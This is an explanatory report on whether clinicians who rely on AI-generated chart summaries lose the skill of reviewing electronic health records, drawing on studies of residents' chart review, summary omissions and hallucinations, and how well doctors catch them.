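# Loss of chart-review skill among clinicians who rely on AI summaries

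## What chart review is and how relying on summaries could weaken it

In chart review, clinicians read a patient's record before deciding what to do for the patient. Hospitals keep this record, which clinicians still call the chart, as an electronic health record (EHR). It holds notes, test results, vital signs, medications, orders and imaging reports. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) describes chart review as searching, selecting and synthesizing this information, and cites studies in which it takes roughly 30 to 40 percent of the time clinicians spend in the EHR.

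Many hospitals now offer clinicians a short summary of the chart written by a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Hospitals expect clinicians to catch any errors in this AI summary by checking it against the chart, a step known as verification. But clinicians who read summaries instead of charts may get worse at reading charts, or never get good at it, and then be unable to verify the summaries.

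### One patient before morning rounds

In teaching hospitals, much of the chart review falls to residents, who are qualified doctors in specialty training (called interns in their first year). Early each morning they "preround", reading up on their patients so that they can present them to the team and to the attending, the senior doctor in charge. In *Usability challenges with electronic health records (EHRs) during prerounding on pediatric inpatients* (2022), Alami, Hammonds and colleagues filmed residents at the University of Virginia working through real children's charts in a simulated session, and analyzed 20 of the recordings. In *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* (2025), Zhang, Mosier and Subbian followed nine intensive care teams for 35 hours. The patient below, a 68-year-old man on his third day in hospital with pneumonia, is invented,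 but the screens and the problems with them come from these two studies.

The resident sits down at a quarter to six, and rounds start around eight. Like most of the clinicians Zhang and colleagues observed, she opens the notes first. The plan in yesterday's progress note is to continue the antibiotic, continue furosemide (a diuretic) for the patient's heart failure, and hold lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can harm an impaired kidney. Most of the paragraph is identical to the one from the day before. The Virginia residents spent longer on the notes page than on any other, an average of 1 minute 28 seconds, much of it skimming long paragraphs for the few lines that mattered.

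Next she checks the labs. This morning's creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys filter less, is 1.9, and the screen flags it as high. The flag doesn't show earlier results, so she scrolls back and finds 1.4 yesterday and 1.1 on the day he came in. The Virginia residents found trends like this tedious to piece together. They had to hover over a result to see its normal range, and some tests did not appear on the main results page. On the intake and output page, she adds up his urine, which has halved since yesterday. His blood pressure has gradually fallen overnight. Any one of these changes could have another explanation, but together they point to a kidney injury.

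So she looks for a cause in the medication administration record, where nurses log each dose they give. A nurse gave him lisinopril at nine yesterday morning, although the note lists it as on hold. He has also had five doses of ibuprofen, which a night doctor ordered for chest pain and which no note mentions. Combining ibuprofen, lisinopril and a diuretic is a well-known risk to the kidneys. She walks to the bedside to make sure, and the nurse confirms both drugs. Zhang and colleagues often saw clinicians check in person like this, because the clinicians knew that the record could be out of date. One clinician found a patient on a ventilator with no ventilator order in the chart.

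She arrives at rounds with a handwritten sheet and a picture of the patient's condition. His pneumonia is improving, but his kidneys are failing, probably because of his drugs, and two of those drugs should be stopped today. Alami and colleagues call this picture a mental model. No single page of the chart contains it, so she had to build it by comparing pages.

The Virginia residents spent an average of 6 minutes 27 seconds on each patient and opened an average of 12.3 pages. They spent about half the time on labs and notes, a third on vital signs and fluid balance, and the rest on medications and orders. Their routes through the chart differed a lot, and the group opened more than 58 different pages across two patients. Unaided chart review is not a gold standard, because residents tested on simulated charts miss a good deal of the information in them.

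### Why hospitals want summaries

Patients' charts are now often too long for clinicians to read in full. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. In 2006, the record system's first year, the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022, the median had risen to 359 notes and 58,662 words, and to 95,411 words for patients who were then admitted to a general ward. Nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Reading the median chart at 250 words a minute would take almost four hours, excluding lab and radiology reports, which the researchers did not count.

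Individual notes have grown too, largely through copying. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analyzed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. The median resident note grew from 9,196 characters in 2017 to 11,092 in 2022, while the share of text that residents had copied from elsewhere in the chart rose from 42 to 56 percent. Residents typed or dictated only 9 percent of the 2022 text.

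Clinicians have little time to review charts. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite a figure of just over five minutes per chart, from a 2020 analysis of about 100 million outpatient encounters. Complex patients take far longer. The physicians in the study by Emén and colleagues needed 24 minutes 20 seconds per case for charts of about 1,000 to 3,000 pages, even with a purpose-built tool and summaries that a physician had mostly written in advance. There is also a business reason to cut review time. Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, used data on 218,610 US physicians, who spent 24.5 minutes in the record per clinic visit across all tasks. Physicians who spent less than 3.2 minutes per visit on chart review tended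 to see more patients per day. This is a correlation, and the data cannot show whether the quick reviewers missed anything.

Vendors sell AI summaries as a way to make chart review easier. Oracle says the purpose is to put what a clinician needs on a single screen, so that nobody has to search different parts of the chart for it. Epic, a major vendor whose record system the Virginia hospital uses, reported in early 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month.

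The software works in roughly the same way across products. It gathers part of the chart, passes the text to a language model with instructions, and displays the output. The Epic tool that Kahl and colleagues tested in 2024 drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient notes, and used one fixed set of instructions for every specialty. It could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including both the notes and the summary, while the median Wisconsin chart was about 98,000 tokens long. Newer models accept far more text, so that limit is out of date, but somebody still has to choose which parts of the chart to include.

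Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) made that choice explicit in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. They listed what a doctor needs to know when admitting a patient with heart failure, had a model extract those items from past notes, and then had it turn the extracts into prose that ended with references to the source notes. Other tools provide the references as links. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, still in testing in January 2026, searches scanned documents and images as well as notes and links its answers to their sources. The links are meant to let clinicians verify the output, and hospitals ask them to do so. In its training slides, *From Notes to Knowledge*, Akron Children's asks clinicians to imagine a new patient in clinic when they are "already running behind", offers them a summary of the past three years, and reminds them to review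 it for accuracy.

### Ways to lose a skill

Researchers use the terms deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling for three ways a clinician's skill might suffer, and *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a set. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. An attending who once noticed a drifting creatinine unprompted might no longer do so after two years of summaries. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill at all, which is a risk for an intern whose every chart has come with a summary. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls something very similar "upskilling inhibition". Mis-skilling means learning a tool's errors as correct practice. A resident who has read hundreds of summaries that leave out the medication log might conclude that a proper review does not include it.

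Deskilling and never-skilling have to be measured differently. Deskilling should show up as a fall in a person's unaided performance, meaning how well they do with the tool switched off. Never-skilling produces no fall because the person never had the skill, so a researcher would have to compare trainees who learned with summaries against trainees who learned without them.

Automation bias is a separate problem from skill loss. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. It occurs while people are using the tool, and even a highly skilled reader can fall into it when busy. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, also distinguishes between a capacity that fades from disuse and a judgment that the tool distorts. The two problems may reinforce each other, since someone who has stopped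 reading charts has less basis for questioning a confidently worded summary.

### Bainbridge's argument

The general argument is more than forty years old and comes from factories. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on to monitor them and step in when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement takes away the practice operators need for the job that remains. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and an operator's working knowledge of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Yet operators have to step in just when the plant is malfunctioning, which calls for more skill than usual. Monitoring also takes knowledge,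 because operators have to know what correct operation looks like.

She also worried that the first years of automation might look better than they were, because the people monitoring the new systems were former manual operators. They relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. A hospital that introduces summaries today is in a similar position, because its attendings learned by reading full charts.

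Bainbridge also described a practice that is even closer to chart review, and to prerounding in particular. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They came away with a set of predictions and decisions about the plant, which mattered more than the raw readings. She doubted that requiring a routine such as keeping a log could replace this preparation, because operators "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

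The analogy is limited because her operators might have only minutes or seconds to act, while a resident who doubts a summary can open the chart and read it. Reading also has no real counterpart to the fine timing of manual control adjustments. The paper is mostly reasoning from earlier studies and doesn't measure how fast a cognitive skill decays.

### The chain of claims

Applied to charts, the worry is really five claims, each of which could fail on its own:

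1. Clinicians read the summary in place of the chart.
2. They therefore get less practice at chart review.
3. With less practice the skill weakens, or in trainees never forms.
4. Verifying a summary takes that same skill.
5. Patients are therefore less safe.

There is some direct evidence that summaries replace reading. Verma and colleagues gave eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with a summary as well. When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it exclusively for 69.5 percent of the questions. This share varied by topic, at 82.7 percent for past cardiac procedures and 27.6 percent for reasons to avoid a particular class of heart drug. Their answers were about as accurate from the summary (88.0 percent correct) as from the record (86.4 percent). Physicians in a study by Emén and colleagues, by contrast,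 opened 8.3 original notes per case even when they had good summaries. But they worked in a quiet room with no time limit, unlike clinicians on a ward at six in the morning.

Whether summaries reduce practice depends on how clinicians reviewed charts before. Nobody was reading all 58,662 words. A summary that replaces two minutes of hurried skimming takes away less practice than one that replaces the kind of search the resident made about her patient's kidneys. The effect also depends on how clinicians use any time they save. In the heart failure study, the average time was 9.5 minutes with access to a summary and 10.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

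Bainbridge's reasoning makes it plausible that skill weakens without practice, and there is some evidence of this in other medical tasks. How quickly chart-review skill would weaken is unknown. Reading a chart draws on knowledge of disease and drugs that doctors still use all day, which might slow the loss. The habit of checking the medication log when creatinine rises seems easier to lose.

### Checking a statement and finding an omission

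Checking a summary requires chart-review skill much more for one kind of error than for the other. Suppose the resident had started from an AI summary of the same patient, with a link for each sentence. The summary lists pneumonia improving on antibiotics, a creatinine of 1.9 this morning, furosemide continuing for heart failure, and a scan on admission that showed a blood clot in the lung.

There was no clot. The summary's claim of one is an unsupported statement (often called a hallucination), meaning that nothing in the chart backs it up. The error is dangerous because a doctor might prescribe blood thinners to treat the clot. But even an intern in her first week could catch it if she thought to click the link to the radiology report, which concludes that there is no clot.

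The ibuprofen is an omission, something important in the chart that the summary leaves out. She can check every sentence against its link and still not find it, because a missing sentence has no link. If the software had drawn only on notes, it could not have included the ibuprofen, since no note mentioned it. To find it, she has to do the chart review herself. She has to question the 1.9, scroll back to the 1.1, ask what could have happened in two days, and open the medication log. Kahl and colleagues write, "Missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations", though they did not measure detection. In their test, physicians reported missing information far more often than invented information.

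Links can also mislead because a clinician who verifies a summary only against the notes it cites will miss any errors in those notes. Suppose the summary also listed lisinopril as on hold since admission. The link would open yesterday's note, which wrongly lists the drug as on hold, and the clinician would accept the statement. When Grattan and colleagues compared the copied text in 173 resident notes with the medication log, lab results and other primary sources, they found at least one error in 86 percent of the notes. One note listed a patient's quetiapine, a psychiatric drug, as on hold while nurses were still giving it. A single reviewer checked the notes, all from one unit, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere.

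A clinician could lose much of her chart-review skill and still catch a blood clot that appears only in the AI summary, but she would no longer be able to notice missing information or conflicts between two parts of the chart.

Even then, patients would not necessarily be harmed. Other people catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues saw an attending who doubted a medication summary go into the room and find that the patient was not on the drug. Care that relies on summaries should also be compared with the care patients get now, from tired people skimming enormous charts. A summary that mentions an old drug allergy a hurried resident would have missed helps that patient, even if relying on summaries erodes the resident's skill over the years. Safety could improve on average while clinicians became less able to cope with the cases where the summary fails.

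No study has tested this whole chain. Natali and colleagues wrote in 2025 that medicine lacked systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found one study, on colonoscopy, with direct evidence that doctors lost skill after working with AI. He selected the studies by himself and did not aim to be exhaustive, but searches of PubMed and arXiv for work since June 2025 also found no direct study of chart review. Such a study would have clinicians review charts without summaries and score what they found, then score them again on new charts after they had worked with summaries for some months. It would compare them with colleagues who had not used summaries.

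## How much residents find in a full chart without AI

About a decade before hospitals had AI summaries, doctors at Oregon Health and Science University began measuring how well trainees review a chart. They created fictional intensive care patients in a copy of the hospital's record system, planted problems in the charts, and counted how many problems the trainees noticed. The results are the nearest thing to a baseline for the chart-review skill that AI summaries might erode.

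### Fourteen problems in ten minutes

Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, tested 116 trainees on rotation in the intensive care unit. The group included 55 interns, 35 residents past their intern year, and 26 fellows, who have finished residency and are training in a subspecialty. Each trainee read a written handover, then had ten minutes to review the chart, which held hourly vital signs, fluid balance, lab results, and notes from doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists. They then presented the patient to a researcher and proposed changes in treatment, much as on morning rounds. The researcher scored the presentation against a list of 14 safety issues in the chart.

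First-time participants found about 39 percent of the issues, or between five and six of the 14. Only 21 percent noticed that an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidney function, which requires checking the dose in the medication log against the creatinine in the labs. Only 22 percent recognized that the patient was too heavily sedated, and 53 percent noticed a worrying change in blood pressure that had lasted more than a day.

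Eighty-five percent of the issues were each found by between a fifth and four-fifths of the trainees, and different trainees found different issues. This looks more like the lack of a reliable routine for going through a chart than a shared gap in medical knowledge.

Individual scores also varied widely. *Sex Differences in Electronic Health Record Navigation Strategies* (2021), a later analysis from the same group, covers 93 physicians who did the exercise with an eye tracker. They too found about 39 percent of the issues on average, but scores within one standard deviation of that average ranged from about three issues to about eight. Physicians who scanned quickly across the screen did no better or worse than those who looked longer at particular points. The 93 may include some of the people in the 2014 study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

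The test was harder than real work in some ways. Trainees had ten minutes to go through several days of data on an intensive care patient, who generates more than 1,400 data items a day, not counting notes and medication orders. They did the exercise in the afternoon, after a full day of rounds, and without the note templates that many of them normally used. They also worked alone, whereas on a real ward a pharmacist, nurse or attending might have caught some of what they missed. The researchers counted only what trainees mentioned, so anyone who saw a problem but forgot to bring it up got no credit.

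In other ways it was easier, because trainees had one patient to review instead of the usual five or six and knew they were taking part in a study. Ten minutes is also more than the six and a half that the Virginia residents spent on each child's chart, although those children were not in intensive care. The 39 percent is best read as the share of problems one trainee finds alone in a hurry. It doesn't measure the share an entire team misses or how attendings would have scored, since the Oregon group tested only trainees.

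### The second attempt

Right after the presentation, a researcher went back through the chart with the trainee and explained what the trainee had missed. They began with the labs, looking at trends in kidney function and blood counts and how to graph them. Then they went through the medication log, discussing correct doses and where to find drug levels. Next they compared three screens that display vital signs in different ways, and they finished with the ventilator settings and fluid balance.

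Twenty-five trainees took the test again with a different chart, most of them more than four weeks later. The average share of issues they found rose from about 40 percent to about 63 percent. A larger share of trainees noticed the antibiotic dose (48 percent), the sedation (47 percent) and the blood pressure (78 percent).

Among trainees doing the exercise for the first time, interns found 30 percent of the issues, residents 42 percent and fellows 49 percent. Fellows are usually at least three years ahead of interns and scored 19 points higher, while trainees who repeated the exercise gained about 23 points in less than a year. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the exercise, rather than extra time on the wards, produced most of the gain. That seems right, since a few more weeks of ordinary work would be unlikely to take a group of mostly residents past the fellows.

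But there was no randomized control group, and nobody repeated the test without a debriefing. The 25 trainees who repeated it were those who happened to be in the unit on another testing day, at a single hospital. After the first chart, they also knew to look for planted problems, and both charts had a wrong antibiotic dose, a change in blood pressure and an oversedated patient. The trainees with the lowest first scores improved the most, which the researchers take as a sign that the exercise helps those who struggle. Some of that improvement is probably regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next.

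Holderried, Heine and colleagues (2014) ran a German trial with a control group, *Problem-Based Training Improves Recognition of Patient Hazards by Advanced Medical Students*. They randomized 123 fifth-year students at the University of Tübingen and analyzed the 88 who completed every test. The students reviewed fictional paper charts, each with 12 hazards. In one chart, a kidney transplant patient was on penicillin despite being allergic to it, and the dose of the drugs protecting the transplant was ten times too high.

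Half the students received 15 hours of chart-review training over a week, including a lecture, practice charts and discussions of those charts with a teacher. The others spent the week practicing ultrasound and needle procedures, and then the groups swapped. At the start, the students found 17 percent of the hazards. After the first week, the students with chart-review training found 42 percent and the ultrasound group found 29 percent. Once everyone had taken both courses, they found 56 percent.

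The 13-point gap after the first week is good evidence that the training worked. But the ultrasound group also improved, from 17 to 29 percent, even though their only work with charts had been the first test. So some of the Oregon trainees' 23-point gain probably came from taking the test twice.

A later trial at Tübingen found no improvement. Holderried, Herrmann-Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Electronic charts do not facilitate the recognition of patient hazards*, gave fifth-year students a lecture on all the types of hazard they would meet and two hours of instruction in the electronic record. The students then had 30 minutes to review a chart, were told which hazards they should have found, and reviewed a second chart the next day. One chart was on paper and the other on screen. The median student found 5 of the 12 hazards both times.

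The researchers suspect that switching between paper and screen made it harder for the students to apply what they had learned. The lecture may also have already delivered most of the benefit. The score of 5 out of 12, or 42 percent, matches what the trained students scored after their week in the earlier trial, but the cases were different, so the comparison is loose. A single debriefing doesn't always produce a gain like Oregon's.

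### Which screens residents open

Stephenson and colleagues could not tell whether trainees who missed the antibiotic dose had never opened the medication log or had read it without seeing the problem. In other studies, the Oregon group tracked trainees' screen use and eye movements. Residents took very different routes through the same chart, and only a handful of screens were opened by everyone. Those who used certain screens were more likely to spot the planted problems.

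Miller, Scholl and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp*, turned these findings into a lesson for 71 interns in their second or third month. An instructor spent about an hour taking groups of five to seven through a simulated intensive care chart, using a script that listed 11 "high-yield" screens to check and two low-yield ones to avoid. The researchers had chosen the high-yield screens by surveying senior intensive care doctors and looking at what had helped in earlier simulations. Each intern then had 20 minutes alone with a new chart while software recorded the screen. Afterwards, the instructor showed the interns how the recommended route would have led them to the problems planted in the chart.

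Miller and colleagues compared the recordings with those of 62 residents from earlier studies, who had reviewed the same or similar charts without the lesson. Seventy-three percent of the interns opened all ten of the most commonly used screens, compared with 45 percent of the residents. The interns used eight of the 11 recommended screens more often than the residents did, and the two discouraged screens less often. They also opened more distinct screens, an average of 20.2 compared with 17.5, but there was no clear difference in total screen views. The interns seem to have worked through the chart more systematically, going back and forth less between the same few pages.

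Forty-three percent of interns who had already worked in intensive care graphed lab results, compared with 19 percent of the others. A graph is the quickest way to see creatinine rising gradually over several days, so interns may be more likely to keep some habits once they have needed them for a real patient.

Miller and colleagues didn't report how many of the planted problems the interns found, so the boot camp shows that two or three hours of teaching can change where interns look, but only suggests that they would catch more problems. Miller and colleagues also didn't test the interns before the lesson or randomize the comparison. The interns had 20 minutes with the chart, while Stephenson and colleagues had allowed ten. If the comparison residents also had the shorter limit, the extra time could explain some of the additional screens the interns viewed.

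Six months later, about half the interns answered a survey. They said they were still using the recommended screens, but more of them had gone back to the low-yield ones. Nobody recorded what they actually did on the wards.

### What students learn about charts

Most new doctors have had little teaching in chart review. In *The Electronic Health Record Objective Structured Clinical Examination*, Biagioli, Elliot and colleagues (2017) tested 71 students at one US institution and 211 at another. The students saw an actor playing a patient and used an electronic record while an examiner worked through a checklist. They communicated well with the patient, for example by keeping eye contact and leaving the computer alone when the patient expressed a worry, but were weak at reviewing the medical history and checking the medication and allergy lists. Most did not improve over the year, despite spending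 it in clinics and hospitals.

In *Electronic Health Record Skills Workshop for Medical Students*, Zavodnick and Kouvatsos (2019) cite a worse result from 2010. Students examined an actor playing a patient with sudden chest pain, and 79 percent of them overlooked an earlier heart attack mentioned in the record. All the students had routine training in the record system and a year of clinical experience. Zavodnick and Kouvatsos point out that medical schools teach students how to ask patients useful questions but don't routinely teach them to do the same with a record.

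More recent evidence is similar. Ramkumar, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Care*, gave 60 final-year students from three London medical schools a half-day course that included practice on simulated records. Nearly two-thirds had never had formal training in navigating a record. Before the course, the students were 92 percent accurate at retrieving something simple, such as a recent lab result, but 71 percent accurate when they had to combine several parts of the record, such as to reconcile conflicting medication lists.

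After the course, accuracy on the harder tasks rose to 82 or 85 percent (the paper gives both figures), and the average time per task fell from 8.5 minutes to 6.9. The study had no control group, and because the students took the second test right after the course, it doesn't show whether the gain lasted. The scores from before the course are more informative. The students could already look up a fact, which is enough to check a linked sentence in an AI summary, but they made far more mistakes when they had to combine parts of the record, as they would have to do to find an omission.

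Residency doesn't reliably teach chart review. In *Examining Pediatric Resident Electronic Health Records Use During Prerounding* (2023), Alami and colleagues note that formal training rarely gives residents all the skills they need for prerounding, so newer residents often copy more experienced ones. If the experienced residents skip the medication log, interns will probably learn to skip it too. Traditional assessments of residents' clinical skills also often leave out the electronic record, according to *A Path Toward Creating an Inpatient Electronic Health Record OSCE* (2025), a webinar for residency educators.

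Some programs use simulated records for teaching. Rubin, Kola and colleagues (2025), in *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, searched the literature from 2010 to 2022 and found only 19 studies of teaching that deliberately used the record to help residents learn, excluding courses that only taught them to operate the software. The Oregon simulation is one of the 19. In another, residents at Indiana University spent two hours writing admission orders for critically ill patients from three sets of real, anonymized data. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 44 to 81 percent among those who finished all three, again with no control group.

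### How much there is to lose

Doctors already missed much of what matters in a chart before AI summaries arrived. The Oregon fellows, the most experienced people in the study, missed half the problems. Students in the studies from Tübingen, London and the US had trouble with the same kind of task well before they had AI summaries. A hospital that finds its residents poor at checking summaries in 2026 therefore can't assume that the summaries are the cause.

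Clinicians who score low still have some skill to lose, although some would say a skill this weak is not worth protecting. The average Oregon intern found about four of 14 problems, and the average fellow found about seven. If reading charts every day accounts for some of that difference, an intern who reads summaries instead might keep finding only about four. That would be never-skilling, and few programs would notice because few test for it.

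However, it is uncertain how much daily reading contributes. The fellows were different people from the interns, and many had chosen to specialize in intensive care, so they would have known more about sedation and ventilators regardless of how they read the chart. In the group's first study, of 39 trainees, those with more training did no better than those with less.

Residents learn chart review slowly from ordinary work, partly because they get so little feedback. A resident who overlooks a wrong antibiotic dose will usually hear about it only if a colleague catches the mistake, and may never hear about it if the patient recovers anyway. An earlier Tübingen study, which Holderried and colleagues describe in their 2014 paper, found that students with more weeks of hospital placements were no better at finding hazards. Students who had reviewed at least one chart themselves did better, though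 they may have been keener to begin with.

So if summaries replace some of a resident's routine chart reading, the resident may lose less skill than we would expect from the lost hours. A few hours a year of simulated charts with good debriefing might make up for it. This is optimistic, because the Oregon trainees also read full charts every day at work. Nobody has tested whether occasional simulation can build or maintain the skill in someone who otherwise reads only summaries.

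Nobody has yet done a before-and-after study of whether relying on AI summaries weakens chart-review skill, but the same simulations could be used for one. The two Oregon charts would suit it because first-time participants found nearly the same share of the issues in each, 39.5 percent and 39.4 percent. The researchers would have to delay the debriefing until after the second test, since the debriefing is itself training. They would also need a comparison group, because the Tübingen ultrasound group gained 12 points between its first and second charts, and a practice effect of that size could hide an equally large loss of skill.

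## What doctors notice when they read AI summaries of charts

Doctors most often fault AI summaries for missing information. Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians at UC San Diego, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, try Epic's summary tool on recent patients' records in August and September 2024. The physicians rated 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by type and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 20 of confusing information, 5 of invented or wrong information, and 27 references to the limit on how much text the tool could handle.

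Some of the missing information was in notes that the tool had processed. For example, one summary omitted a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes mentioned it.

One of the five errors involved aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors usually start to consider replacing the valve when the narrowing is severe. Kahl and colleagues write in their discussion that the summary changed moderate stenosis to severe, but according to the physician's comment, which they also print, the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The comment is probably right, since the physician was comparing the two texts. If so, the danger was a delayed operation rather than an unnecessary one. Either grade would have looked plausible, so a doctor who didn't know the patient could have caught the mistake only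 by opening the cardiology note.

Clinicians at NYU Langone Health reported a similar mix of errors. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Epic's tool with 22 volunteer outpatient clinicians. They left feedback on 444 summaries, marking 86 as too short or missing something important and 13 as inaccurate or made up. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not on a blood thinner. Several of the other reported inaccuracies turned out to be the clinicians' mistakes. In some of these cases, the summary was correct and the clinician had overlooked the information in the chart.

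The San Diego counts include only the errors that physicians noticed and reported. Unnoticed omissions and plausible false statements that nobody checked aren't counted. So the figures can't show how often the tool made each kind of error, or what share of its errors the physicians caught.

### Errors that nobody reported

Researchers who search summaries systematically find many more errors. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past admissions at an academic medical center to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary of the hospital stay. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, summarize 25 other admissions, and used their own model to pick out important sentences each summary seemed to omit. Two board-certified clinicians with access to the full notes judged the top ten candidates for each summary. They found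 an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed.

The San Diego physicians reported about one omission for every three summaries they commented on. The two figures are not directly comparable, because summaries of a hospital stay have more to cover, and one vote out of two is a lenient standard. Each candidate also came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made it look more important. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that voluntary comments miss most omissions. Judging a list of candidates is also much easier than finding the omissions.

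Voluntary feedback probably also misses most unsupported statements. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that lets clinicians question a patient's chart in a chat window. They used a language model to check 719 of its summaries from late 2025 against the patients' records, and it flagged an average of 2.33 statements per summary that the record contradicted or did not support. Only about 5 percent of users gave any feedback, and two-thirds of that was positive.

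The Stanford figure may be too high, because automated checkers make mistakes too. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, ran a similar check on Scout, a chart-search tool at Duke that links each statement to its source. When they reviewed 17 flagged statements by hand, they found that the chart supported 11. If Stanford's checker was wrong equally often, the true figure would be closer to 0.8 per summary. That is a rough guess from five patients' results, but still far above the San Diego rate of 5 in 147.

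Clinicians may notice more when they have to use the text. In a pilot at a breast surgery clinic, an AI tool drafted patients' histories from outside records. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40 percent of cases and found 45 percent of the summaries not thorough enough.

### AI summaries and doctors' summaries

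Doctors make mistakes when they summarize charts too. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues had seven British primary care doctors write 70 fictional patient records, each with ten consultations spread over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record were both told to summarize its important points in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other doctors from the group, who had the full record to check against, then rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

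The raters slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. They thought GPT-4 was better at avoiding important omissions but included far more superfluous detail. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors', and called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor raised a patient's diabetes medication because blood sugar control was getting worse. The doctor had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened.

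That mistake is hard to spot because the drug, the dose increase and the diabetes are all real, and only the reason is wrong. The rater caught it by going back to the record, which was short enough to read in full. The doctors who wrote the summaries needed a median of about seven minutes to read a record, and a standard appointment in their country lasts ten minutes.

The blinding mostly failed, since the raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90 percent of the time. They were also co-authors of the paper, so their opinion of AI could have influenced the scores in either direction. Because nobody knew how many errors the summaries contained, the 11 and the 12 are again counts of the errors readers noticed.

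In a larger Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a hospital in Groningen. Each pair consisted of a physician's account of a patient's stay and one drafted by an Epic tool. Four junior and four senior clinicians rated the summaries, with two raters for each pair. They scored the AI versions lower for completeness, about the same for correctness and higher for conciseness. Both raters trusted the physician's version in 96 percent of cases and the AI version in 85 percent.

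The two studies may differ on omissions because the tasks were so different. GPT-4 summarized a short record that contained all the information about a fictional patient. The Groningen tool summarized a real hospital stay, and it received lab results and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in a note.

### How much readers miss with the source in front of them

To measure what share of errors readers catch, researchers need a list of the errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had such a list in a small study of a tool that flags possible omissions and unsupported statements in medical summaries. GPT-5 labeled whether each sentence in the source text was important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the AI summary covered it. An important sentence that the AI summary didn't cover counted as an omission.

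Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 documents, which were either transcripts of doctor-patient conversations or hospital records. They read the source and the AI summary, highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, and then edited the summary. In 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, they could also see the tool's flags.

| Share of omissions found | Clinician's highlights, no aid | Clinician's highlights, with aid | Highlights plus the tool's flags |
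|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Clinician 2 | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Clinician 3 | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| All reviews | 50.4% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

Bedi and colleagues report in their summary that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4 to 79.0 percent with the tool. But the 79.0 percent includes every omission the tool flagged, even if the clinician disagreed with the flag or never looked at it. The clinicians' own detection rose by about 10 percentage points, to 60.3 percent, which was not a statistically significant gain (p = 0.08).

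The aid also made no difference to the edited summaries. In a GPT-5 recheck of 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. The clinicians may not have thought the extra omitted information was worth adding.

The unaided result is more relevant to skill. Clinicians who knew they were looking for omissions and spent more than 11 minutes on each document missed about half of the omissions. The documents were also short, averaging 52 sentences for the conversations and 115 for the hospital records. A resident with six minutes to review a full chart would probably do worse.

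However, the clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review as important, and only 15 percent of those were on GPT-5's list. Some of the "missed" omissions may therefore be sentences that a reasonable doctor would leave out. The clinicians also differed from each other. One found 20 percent of the omissions unaided and another found 70 percent, so an average of three people can't represent doctors in general.

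The clinicians handled unsupported statements no better than omissions. Without the aid, they removed or rewrote 47 percent of the sentences that GPT-5 had labeled as unsupported. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which physicians looking for planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

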